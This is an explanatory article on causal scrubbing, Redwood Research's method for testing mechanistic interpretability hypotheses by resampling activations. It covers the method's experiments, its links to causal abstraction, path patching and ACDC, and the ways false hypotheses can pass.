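# Causal scrubbing after 2022: how the method was received, what it led to, and why its makers left the field

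## What is causal scrubbing, and what did its authors find with it?

Causal scrubbing is a procedure for testing explanations of how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A researcher writes an explanation in a fixed format. An algorithm then works out which of the network's internal values could be swapped without harming performance if the explanation were correct, swaps them, and measures how much of that performance remains.

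Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on reducing risks from advanced AI, released causal scrubbing on 2 December 2022. It published the method in a sequence of four posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. The main post, *Causal Scrubbing*, explains the method, another contains appendices, and two report experiments. The main post has eight authors, among them Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt.

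The authors objected that interpretability researchers checked their explanations by ad hoc methods. Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to show where the language model GPT-2 stores a fact by altering the neurons in question and observing that the model then behaved as though the altered fact were true. Olsson and colleagues (2022) gave six separate lines of evidence for their account of how language models learn from context. Others ablated parts of a network, overwriting those parts' output, and checked whether performance dropped. To judge any of these results, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth and then rely on personal judgement, which was a poor basis for work on larger models by larger teams. Ablation also rarely shows what information a component carries, even when it shows that the component matters. The authors wanted something closer to property-based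 testing in software, where a program automatically checks that code has the properties its writer intended.

### The formal hypothesis

The thing to explain is the average of some function *f* over a dataset *D*. Usually *f* runs the network on an input and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the prediction falls from the right answer, so the question becomes why the average loss is so low. A hypothesis about this is a tuple of three items, *h* = (*G*, *I*, *c*):

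- *G* is a computational graph of the network, a diagram in which nodes are operations and arrows carry values between them. It must give the same output as *f* on every possible input, but researchers may redraw it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms.
- *I* is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- *c* is a correspondence that assigns each node of *I* to its own node of *G*. Wherever *I* has an arrow, *G* must have the matching one.

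The authors illustrate the method with a small network that takes three numbers, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. Nodes A, B and C each receive the input, and node D receives the outputs of all three. Each input also has a true-or-false label, which *f* uses to compute the loss. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether *z*₁ exceeds 3, B computes whether *z*₂ exceeds 3, and D computes whether at least one of them does. The interpretation represents these three features with nodes A′, B′ and D′. It has no node for C, which amounts to a claim that C is irrelevant to the behaviour.

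The correspondence pairs A′ with A but does not specify how A encodes the value of A′. The test therefore requires only that inputs with the same value of A′ be interchangeable at A, which is weaker than the intuitive claim that A "represents" the feature.

### From the hypothesis to the replacements

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true". The first number is above 3 in each, so A′ has the same value on both. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can run the network on (5, 6, 7) and replace A's activation (the value A takes on that input) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without hurting the network's performance. The swap is also valid at D, because each input has at least one of its first two numbers above 3. It is not valid at B, because the second number is above 3 in the first input but not in the second.

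The hypothesis also permits much freer replacement of anything it treats as irrelevant. A supposedly depends on *z*₁ alone, so the *z*₂ and *z*₃ that reach A may come from any input in the dataset. The same goes for the *z*₁ and *z*₃ that reach B, and for everything that reaches C. All of these are resampling ablations, which replace an activation with the value that the same part of the model takes on another input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of replacement an interchange intervention.

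These changes can't be made together in the original graph, because A should receive an arbitrary *z*₂ and B should receive one that matters, but the same *z*₂ goes to both. Treeification solves this by rewriting the graph so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The copy that leads to A can then change while the copy that leads to B stays the same. In the treeified network, replacing an activation is the same as replacing every copy of the input upstream of it.

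The algorithm never builds this tree explicitly, but it follows the paths one at a time as though it had:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label will serve to compute the loss.
2. Begin at the output node and consider the nodes that feed into it. For each one that has a counterpart in the interpretation, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the reference input on the interpreted feature.
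3. Move to that node and repeat the procedure for the nodes that feed into it, with the newly drawn input now acting as the reference. Continue until the path reaches the input.
4. Where a node has parents that the interpretation leaves out, draw one input at random from the whole dataset and give those parents the activations they take on it.
5. Run each node on the activations assembled for it, up to the output, and record the result.

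Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7) and the input drawn for D is (8, 0, 4). A's activation must then come from an input whose first number exceeds 3, and B's from an input whose second number is 3 or less, even though the reference input's second number is 6. This is a severe test of the claim that D passes on only whether at least one number was large, because if that is true, it should make no difference which number it was. C runs on an unrelated input. One pass through the network therefore combines pieces of several inputs, and the reference input may contribute only its label.

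In step 4, all the omitted parents of a node share one random draw. Without that rule, the score would depend on how the researcher set up the graph, for example on whether a layer appeared as one node or eight.

The average output over many runs is the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed(*h*, *D*), which the test compares with the ordinary average, E[*f*(*d*)]. The two should be about equal if the hypothesis is accurate. Redwood Research proposes the gap between them as a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produces the behaviour, but warns that a false or incomplete hypothesis can also pass.

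In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the post, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give an equivalent definition in terms of probability. It turns both graphs into trees that take *n* copies of the input, and requires every node of the interpretation to receive its inputs with the same joint distribution as when all *n* copies are the same input from the dataset. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, causal scrubbing samples from the one with maximum entropy (the most random), so it randomises everything the hypothesis leaves open. The algorithm can be slow because it visits a node once for each path that runs through it, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

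### Why resample

Earlier work had mostly ablated a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average over the dataset. "Causal Scrubbing" objects to this because of what researchers mean when they say that a component does not matter. The more sensible meaning is that its activations carry no task-relevant information about the particular input. Researchers cannot mean that the network makes no use of the activations at all, because replacing them with enormous numbers wrecks the model in practice. Replacing them with activations from a random other input tests the more sensible claim, because it keeps their usual properties and removes only their connection with the correct answer.

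Replacing activations with zeros or averages changes more than that. The average of a component's activations may be a value that the component never takes, and training has not constrained how the rest of the network responds to it. The appendix describes a hypothetical model that predicts numbers and happens to guess higher when an irrelevant component is set to its average. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and appears to improve the model on data where it guesses too low.

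Replacing an activation with a constant also removes its variation, which can hide a component that matters. In another of the appendix's examples, a model is trained with parts randomly switched off, so it learns a backup for one of its modules. When the module is set to zero, the backup takes over with almost no loss of performance, and the module appears to be unused. If the module's activation is instead taken from another input, the rest of the network still uses it, and performance falls because the information is wrong. The authors concede that the example is artificial, but it distinguishes whether a network can manage without a part from whether it is currently using that part, two questions that ablation studies had tended to conflate.

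### The parenthesis checker

The first experiment used a three-layer transformer (the type of network on which language models are built) that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team had already analysed this model by hand and had an informal account of it to formalise. A string is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses and its nesting depth never drops below zero. On the team's account, three attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) share these checks. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 (numbered by layer, then head, both from zero) test for equal numbers and for an opening parenthesis at the start. Head 2.1 tests the nesting depth.

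Results appear as loss recovered, which places the scrubbed model on a scale between a baseline and the intact network:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

Here the intact model had a loss of 0.0003. For the baseline, the team shuffled the labels at random and got a loss of 4.30. This corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input. Scores can fall below zero if a hypothesis is bad enough, and they can also exceed 100%.

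The hypothesis about what the three heads compute recovered 93%, up from 88% for an earlier version without the check for an opening parenthesis at the start. The team then added claims about where the heads get their information. One claim was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the first position in the string, where head 0.0 has recorded the overall proportion of opening parentheses. Adding it lowered the figure to 88%. Adding instead the claim that head 2.1 combines a separate depth check from every position lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%.

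Redwood Research expected a decline of this sort, since a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements. Testing the full hypothesis mixes up to 51 different inputs in a single run, and 42 of them feed head 2.1. That head marks a string as unbalanced if any position shows a fault, so if it responds to some sign of imbalance that the hypothesis omits, one unlucky draw among the 42 can change its output. The scrubbed model's accuracy makes the 72% result look weaker, since it classified 82% of strings correctly on a dataset where shuffled labels already give 61%. Redwood concluded that its account was subtly wrong in several ways, and suspected that one error was treating a path through head 1.1 as irrelevant.

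### Induction heads

The second experiment concerned a better-known mechanism. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes), then when A appears again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Variengien points out in *Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023) that the term has two definitions, one based on this behaviour and one based on a specific mechanism in two-layer models. Redwood's team picked two heads by their behaviour and then tested whether the textbook mechanism accounts for that behaviour.

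That mechanism takes two steps. Suppose "Dursley" splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once. At the position of "ley", a "previous-token head" in the first layer has recorded that the token before it was "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from it. The query matches the key at the earlier "ley", which contains the record of "urs", and the head copies the value there, "ley", into the prediction. The naive hypothesis is therefore that queries and values come straight from the tokens, and keys come only from the previous-token head.

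The model was attention-only, with two layers of eight heads each. The team measured its loss on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to help. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a loss of 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the two induction heads run on an unrelated text. The percentages are shares of this 0.053 gap, so they measure only what the induction heads contribute and are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker. The hypotheses were also simpler. They state which paths through the network matter, but not what feature each node computes, so all the replacements are unrestricted.

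The naive hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss. The table below gives the loss recovered when the team scrubbed each of the three paths into the induction heads separately, and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
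| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple approximation for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first addition accounted for first-layer heads often attending to the current token, which transforms it in a predictable way before it reaches the induction heads. The second let the induction heads match a run of three tokens instead of one. The team then noticed three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these and the previous-token head unscrubbed brought the score to 91% but explained less about how the model works, just as leaving the whole model unscrubbed would recover 100% and explain nothing. The team therefore went back to the three-token version and added one specific claim, that for the queries these three heads behave as if each attended only to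 the current token. That hypothesis recovered 86%, which is the result in the main post. Accounting for the previous-token head's odd behaviour around quotation marks and a few common words raised the score to 89%.

When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original induction-heads paper and asked them to guess the score, their guesses were roughly in line with the actual 35%. The experiment added a measure of how much the simple explanation leaves out, and an indication that the missing part lies chiefly in how the queries form. Saanum (2025) later found similar evidence in a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the five induction heads examined generally use the context before a repeated token to pick out the right continuation.

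## How is it related to causal abstraction, path patching and automated circuit discovery?

Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford University began testing explanations by swapping activations between inputs before Redwood Research did. In 2020 they used an early version of the technique to study how transformers handle negation and word meaning. Their theory, causal abstraction, treats both the network and the explanation as causal models. They test whether the explanation, which is the simpler model, correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

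### Causal abstraction

An overview by the Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds the first two numbers, holds the subtotal in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds the third number. On the input (1, 3, 5), the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6), the subtotal is 9. Replacing the first subtotal with the second in the researcher's simple model of the addition gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, replacing L3's activation on (1, 3, 5) with its activation on (4, 5, 6). An output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds the subtotal.

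The general condition builds on work by Beckers and Halpern (2019) on causal models. Let G be the network, I the simpler model, and τ a map that translates the network's internal values into those of the simpler model. Then I is a causal abstraction of G if, for every input x and every intervention a,

τ(G_a(x)) = I_τ(a)(x)

Here G_a(x) stands for the values of all the network's nodes on x after intervention a, and τ(a) is the matching intervention on the simpler model. In words, translating the result of an intervention on the network must give the same values as applying the translated intervention to the simpler model.

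In practice nobody knows τ in advance. Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem, because the same pair of inputs produces matching interventions in both models, however the network encodes the subtotal. Comparing the results node by node would still require τ, so the Stanford group compares only the final outputs. Its measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is the probability that the two outputs are equal after a random interchange intervention. When the simpler model has several intermediate nodes, a score of 100% does not establish causal abstraction, because the measure doesn't check their values. It is still more demanding than ordinary accuracy. In 2022 the group showed that a network can answer every test example correctly and still score below 100% on this measure. The group also used interchange interventions to train networks towards a chosen causal structure, whereas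 Redwood used its method mainly to check hypotheses about networks that were already trained.

The causal scrubbing post cited none of this work. The omission came up under a 2023 post, *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, in which Stephen Casper argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety read too little outside their own circle and kept renaming or reinventing others' work. Casper thought causal scrubbing was an exciting way to verify hypotheses, but a commenter suggested that it might be another rediscovery and pointed to the Stanford papers. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that the team had known those papers well before writing its post and considered its own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite them and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper. Researchers who built on causal scrubbing later in 2023 were still citing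 the forum post.

### Where the two tests disagree

Both tests swap activations and look only at the output, but they choose different swaps. The Stanford test makes each swap in both models and checks whether the network's output changes as the simpler model predicts. Causal scrubbing makes swaps only in the network, and only ones that would leave every value in the interpretation unchanged, so the output should not change. In the adding example, the answer should still be 9 if L3's activation on (1, 3, 5) is replaced with its activation on (2, 2, 8), because the first two numbers also sum to 4. Its activation on (4, 5, 6) could not be used, because the first two numbers have a different sum. Since causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to select swaps, the interpretation's output can be of a different kind from the network's, for instance true or false where the network's graph ends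 in a numerical loss.

Because of this restriction, causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that explains nothing. Suppose a researcher claims that every hidden unit in the adding network carries all three input numbers, and that the final node reads the sum off L3's copy. No two different inputs agree on all three numbers, so causal scrubbing permits no swaps between them and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. The Stanford test would reject it. If L3 carried the whole input, moving its activation from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) would give 15, but a network that stores only the subtotal in L3 gives 14.

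The method in the early Stanford papers had its own gap, because it changed only one node of the simpler model at a time. For example, a network might have five identical nodes that each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, with an output that follows the majority. A false hypothesis could claim that two nodes check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both, with the output true if at least four of the five are. Changing a single node never changes the output of the network or the output under the hypothesis, so the false hypothesis passes. Causal scrubbing changes several nodes at once. On a dataset of the numbers 1, 7 and 18, the network's average output is 1/3, but the scrubbed average is 11/48, which exposes the error. By January 2023 the Stanford group was also allowing several simultaneous interventions, which removed this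 disagreement between the two methods.

Treeification still makes causal scrubbing stricter in one respect. For example, a network's input might feed nodes B and C, with B also feeding C and both feeding the output. If a researcher replaces the activations of B and C with values from two other inputs, the original input no longer affects the output, so the output never depends on more than two inputs. The treeified graph has three separate paths (through B, through C, and through B then C), each with its own copy of the input. The output can therefore depend on three different inputs, and a hypothesis may fail on a combination of activations that the Stanford test would never produce.

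A researcher familiar with Redwood's use of the method preferred to call treeification more expressive rather than stricter. It lets someone claim, for example, that a first-layer attention head matters only to one particular head in the second layer. The two descriptions are compatible, because the more exact claim allows the extra swaps. The researcher also thought the ban on changing the interpretation's values was incidental, and that nobody had yet got round to writing up a version without it.

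Treeification also makes causal scrubbing compute-intensive. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. If an interpretation gave each head its own node, a path could go through any one head in each layer or skip that layer, so there would be 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. An interchange intervention on the ordinary graph, by contrast, takes time proportional to the graph's size. Following a random sample of the paths would take less compute, but it is unclear whether the test would stay as strict.

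The two methods also score errors differently. The Stanford test compares outputs one input at a time, while causal scrubbing compares averages over the dataset, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Neither test is therefore stricter overall, though they probably agree on most hypotheses that researchers would seriously propose.

Geiger and colleagues have since brought causal scrubbing into their own theory. Their 2025 paper classes it as a kind of ablation, along with concept erasure and sub-circuit analysis, and describes ablation as abstraction by a "three-variable collider", a causal model in which two variables both affect a third. This supports the commenter's suspicion about the central idea. The earlier Stanford method had neither treeification nor Redwood's rule for choosing swaps, so the team was also right that its algorithm was different.

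### Path patching

Redwood's next method, a general form of path patching, kept causal scrubbing's treeification and dropped most of the rest. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022, while studying how GPT-2 Small identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object. They changed what one attention head passed to the queries, keys or values of another to measure how strongly the two interact. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths through any computational graph. All four authors were at Redwood, and Goldowsky-Dill had also worked on causal scrubbing.

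A path patching hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter for a behaviour. It makes no claim about what any node computes. To test it, the researcher takes a reference input x and a second input x′, feeds x to the listed paths and x′ to all the others, and sees how far the output moves. A small network with two functions shows how this works. If

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

then x appears four times on the right-hand side, once for each path from input to output. Someone who believes that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output can replace the first of these with x′, leave the other three alone, and expect the same answer.

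The measure of failure is the average unexplained effect,

AUE(h) = E[δ(G(x), G_h(x, x′))]

where G_h is the network with the unlisted paths patched and δ is some measure of the difference between two outputs. Dividing by the average total effect (ATE), which is the same quantity when no path counts as important, gives a percentage:

proportion explained = (1 − AUE(h) / ATE) × 100%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. It takes much less compute because each run needs only two inputs.

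They tried it on induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model like the one Redwood used in 2022. They again started with the textbook hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Positional | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Positional, with three recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| As above, with "parroting" | – | – | – | 73.5% |

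The positional refinement, like the first one in 2022, took into account that some first-layer heads attend mostly to their own position. This gave much better results for the queries and values but barely changed the figure for the keys. For the keys, the team had also removed every path from tokens earlier than the previous one, and the small gain suggested that those tokens mattered after all. Letting the induction heads match runs of up to three tokens raised the total to 55.2%.

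To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual words where patching had changed the loss. The patched model did worse on tokens such as "Bat" (from the name "Batiste") when they had already appeared in the text. The team proposed that one of the two heads also does "parroting", a cruder behaviour than induction that raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the paths needed for parroting brought the proportion explained to 73.5%. Much of what the textbook account had missed was therefore a second behaviour in the same head, which refining the induction mechanism alone would not have captured.

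The initial 28.2% is not directly comparable with the 35% that the naive hypothesis recovered in 2022, because the scales differ. The 2022 experiment measured loss only at tokens after which induction tends to help, whereas this one used every token in the first 300 of each text. Both experiments set the baseline by running the two induction heads on unrelated text. In 2022 the team took the difference between the average loss before and after this change, which was 0.053. In 2023 it averaged the absolute change at each token, which gave 0.702. With absolute changes, an improvement at one token cannot offset a deterioration at another, so the same hypothesis could score quite differently on the two scales.

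The choice of the second input also determines what a path patching experiment can find. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it completes with a number 88.1% of the time. That share fell to 82.5% when they added random noise to the input of one attention head, head 5.6, but was 88.0% when they gave the head a different number. They took this as consistent with the head helping to recognise that a number is present and having little to do with which number it is.

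A person still had to propose the paths. In a first attempt to automate this, the team ranked GPT-2 Small's 144 heads by the effect of patching each one and added them to the hypothesis in that order. On the number prompts, the top two heads recovered 72.8% and the top eight 98.0%. The team expected a more careful search to do better.

### Automated circuit discovery

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that looks for a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a behaviour. Several of the researchers did part of the work at Redwood, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso was an author of both ACDC and causal scrubbing.

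The user supplies a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a matching set of "corrupted" prompts that do not, and a threshold *t*. ACDC begins with the network's whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries removing the incoming connections (edges) one by one, where removing an edge means giving it the value it has on the corrupted prompt. It measures the damage by the KL divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here between the predictions of the full network and those of the reduced one. The edge goes for good if

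D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < *t*

and otherwise stays. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

ACDC's best-known result is on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already identified the responsible parts of the model by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which had also been found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On three of five known circuits, it did better than both of the pruning methods that Conmy and colleagues had adapted for comparison. They caution that the manual circuits probably contain errors, which limits what agreement with those circuits can prove.

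Conmy and colleagues explain in an appendix that causal scrubbing inspired ACDC. Each time ACDC tries removing an edge, it tests a causal scrubbing hypothesis, and it accepts the removal if the new hypothesis is not much worse than the old one. To make thousands of these tests practical, they used only hypotheses in which a path either matters or does not. Parts that do not matter all take their values from the same corrupted prompt, so there is no tree of inputs to follow. Parts that matter are never swapped, as though each had a unique value for every possible input.

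That last assumption applies the "explanation" that merely carries the input along to every part of the circuit. In a test of what a network computes, this lets a hypothesis pass without explaining anything, but it does little harm in a search for where the computation happens, because the search favors smaller circuits. As a result, ACDC shows which parts are involved and how they connect, but a researcher still has to work out what they do. Conmy and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, with ACDC suggesting a rough hypothesis and causal scrubbing available to test a detailed one.

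Casper had raised a doubt about this kind of search before the ACDC paper appeared. Removing every part that can go without hurting performance is a form of compression, and Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that pruning alone can make a randomly initialised network perform a task. A small subnetwork that does the job may therefore reveal nothing about how the full network does it. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by scrambling a trained model's weights, which left no mechanism to find, and running the search again. All the methods did much worse on the scrambled model, as they should. The two pruning methods could still partly fit it in some settings, which suggests they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

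ACDC can also miss parts of a circuit. If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second still produces the effect, and then keeps only the second. It also tends to overlook components that work against the behaviour, and its results depend heavily on the choice of metric and replacement activations. It is slow because it tests each edge separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) instead used gradients to estimate the effects of edges. This worked very well, but it was no better at finding both of two interchangeable components.

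By 2025 the people behind these methods were working on a common agenda. Geiger, Garriga-Alonso and Conmy all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems.

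## What does passing or failing the test show?

Redwood Research listed several ways in which a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing.

In the simplest case, two correlated features sort the dataset into the same groups, so hypotheses based on either one permit the same swaps and get the same score. If all the French texts in a dataset were about Paris and none of the others were, a researcher could mistake a detector of French for a detector of Paris without changing the score.

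The test can also leave part of a hypothesis untested, because a swap requires two inputs that agree exactly on a feature, and the dataset may not contain a second one. This can happen when the feature is a continuous quantity, or particular names at particular positions in a long text. Redwood had tried a version that allows swaps between nearly equal values, but had not settled how to combine two hypotheses in it.

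Other false passes come from omissions that improve performance. A network may contain a heuristic that usually works and a second circuit that counteracts it. In GPT-2 Small's mechanism for finding the indirect object, for example, some attention heads lower the score of the name that other heads promote. On prompts where the heuristic is right, these heads only reduce performance. If a hypothesis leaves them out, the algorithm can disconnect them from the input, and the resulting gain can mask the loss from wrongly omitting another part.

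The team also invented a guessing game in which this effect is extreme. A model receives a number and must guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that the model cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model may also answer "I don't know" for 0 points. Its best policy is to guess in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and to answer "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, this policy averages 0.25 points.

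Now suppose a researcher claims that the model knows the right answer in hard mode. Under this hypothesis, a hard question whose answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy question on which the model guesses 1. Half the swaps for hard questions therefore produce a confident, correct answer, and the hard-mode average rises from 0 to 5. The easy-mode average falls to 0.25, because half the guesses become "I don't know". The scrubbed model averages 2.625 across both modes, more than ten times the real figure. A surplus that large would look suspicious, but a smaller one could offset a shortfall elsewhere without anyone noticing.

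As a remedy, Redwood proposed an adversary who tries to make the hypothesis more specific. Each added detail forbids some swaps, and if any of them changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. Hard questions could then swap only with hard ones, and the average would return to 0.25. The team did not know how to handle an adversary who wants to redraw the network's graph in a way that conflicts with the original hypothesis. It also doubted that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, and preferred to treat explanations as arguments that later arguments may overturn.

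### Tests with known answers

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small graphs they built themselves, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. Redwood supplied its code and computing resources.

Their first graph added four digits in a fixed order. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits. The true order gave a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the two digits that the graph adds first made no difference, as expected, because their subtotal is the same either way. Other swaps raised the error, and it was higher for hypotheses with more incorrect intermediate sums, so on this task the score was a good measure of how wrong a hypothesis was.

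The test cannot separate hypotheses that are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input. Quicksort and mergesort are different algorithms, but both sort a list. If a single node of the interpretation stands for "sorts the list", a perfect score does not show which one the network uses. To find out, a researcher must give each step of quicksort its own node, and the interpretation will then fail if the network uses mergesort. Redwood had made the same point, but Scheurer and colleagues found it easy to forget when a function has one obvious algorithm. The equivalence also only needs to hold on the test data, so two mechanisms that match there may behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

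A more serious failure, which they called cancellation, lets through hypotheses whose outputs are wrong as well. In their main example, the input is a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct answer is the sum of the list. The model adds all the numbers correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that number with the last number of a random other list, which produces four equally likely cases:

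| Original last number | Replacement | Error after the swap | Error before the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

In the second case, the swap lowers the model's output by 2, which happens to correct its mistake. In the third, it raises the output by 2 and doubles the mistake. The average error is (2 + 0 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 2, as before. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

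Comparing the losses case by case reveals the problem. The error changes by 2 in half the cases, so the average absolute change is 1, whereas a true hypothesis would give 0. Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommended looking at individual losses, and Redwood researchers told them that they had begun to do so. Cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because swaps can't reduce the error of a model that has none.

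Redwood's adversary would not have caught this case. The error after a swap is 2 plus the replacement minus the original number. However the adversary restricts the swaps, the two numbers still come from the same pool, so their difference averages zero. An adversary who could pick the worst permitted replacement would insert +1 every time, raising the average error to 3. In the comments on the post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood considered testing a hypothesis on its worst set of permitted swaps, and another commenter pointed out that choosing the single worst replacement is a different and sometimes harsher test. Scheurer and colleagues expected a worst-case score to avoid cancellation but to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

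Another commenter wanted to drop the comparison of losses and compare the outputs of the scrubbed and intact models directly. Two models can be equally far from the correct answers while disagreeing with each other. A defender of the average replied that some of what a network does is random interference between its parts, and that an explanation of why it performs well should not have to reproduce that noise. The critic answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may determine how the model performs on another. The sum example supports the critic, because the model does use the last number, and the same hypothesis would fail on lists where that number varied more widely.

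Shlegeris thought part of the trouble was how Redwood had described the method, and he came to regret calling it a test of hypotheses. In his view, it computes a strong prediction that follows from a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps will leave the average output unchanged. A researcher can then check that prediction. A false hypothesis can imply a true prediction, so a pass is weak evidence, like any single successful prediction.

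### What a low score means

On this view, a failure ought to be more informative than a pass, since a true hypothesis should not make a false prediction. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Redwood, had welcomed causal scrubbing but worried that its standard for a real circuit was too strict. Shlegeris did not share this worry. He could not see how a claim about a network's structure could be true if swaps permitted by that structure damaged the network's performance. He did not know, however, how bad a middling score was.

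That reservation applies to most of the results, because real hypotheses rarely score near 0% or 100%. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote under Redwood's post that they most regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers in the research. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. But at the scores the team got, they thought the explanations could plausibly be either good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be of any use. They proposed still using the score to guide the search for explanations, but judging the results by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

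The parenthesis checker shows how much the scale can mislead. Its full hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings in the dataset are balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, or 87% recovered on the same scale, so the explanation scored worse than a constant prediction. Redwood's team acknowledged that it should have reported this, but still considered the result meaningful. The scrubbed model remains as confident as the original, so each wrong answer adds a lot to its loss, and the team expected it to do much better than the constant prediction once its confidence was adjusted. That is a reasonable defence of the explanation, but it also means that the 72% figure reflects overconfidence as well as missing mechanisms.

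### Is resampling a fair test?

Resampling keeps each activation realistic on its own, but the network may never produce the resulting combination, especially when a single run mixes activations from dozens of inputs.

In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Nanda debated with Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood whether this excuses a low score. Nanda suggested that some of the lost performance might come from "clumsiness in our ablations" rather than from an algorithm the researchers had missed. For example, one attention head might normally cancel part of another's output, and replacing only one of them would leave the network in an odd state. The Redwood side replied that the error might simply mean the explanation was wrong in some important way.

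The reply is persuasive for Nanda's own example. If two heads cancel each other out, the cancellation is part of the mechanism, and a hypothesis that lets them vary independently omits it. The reply is less persuasive where the network fails only because such a combination never came up in training, since that failure is weak evidence about how the network handles ordinary inputs. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the network around the explanation, which might separate the two sources of error but would also change the network under study.

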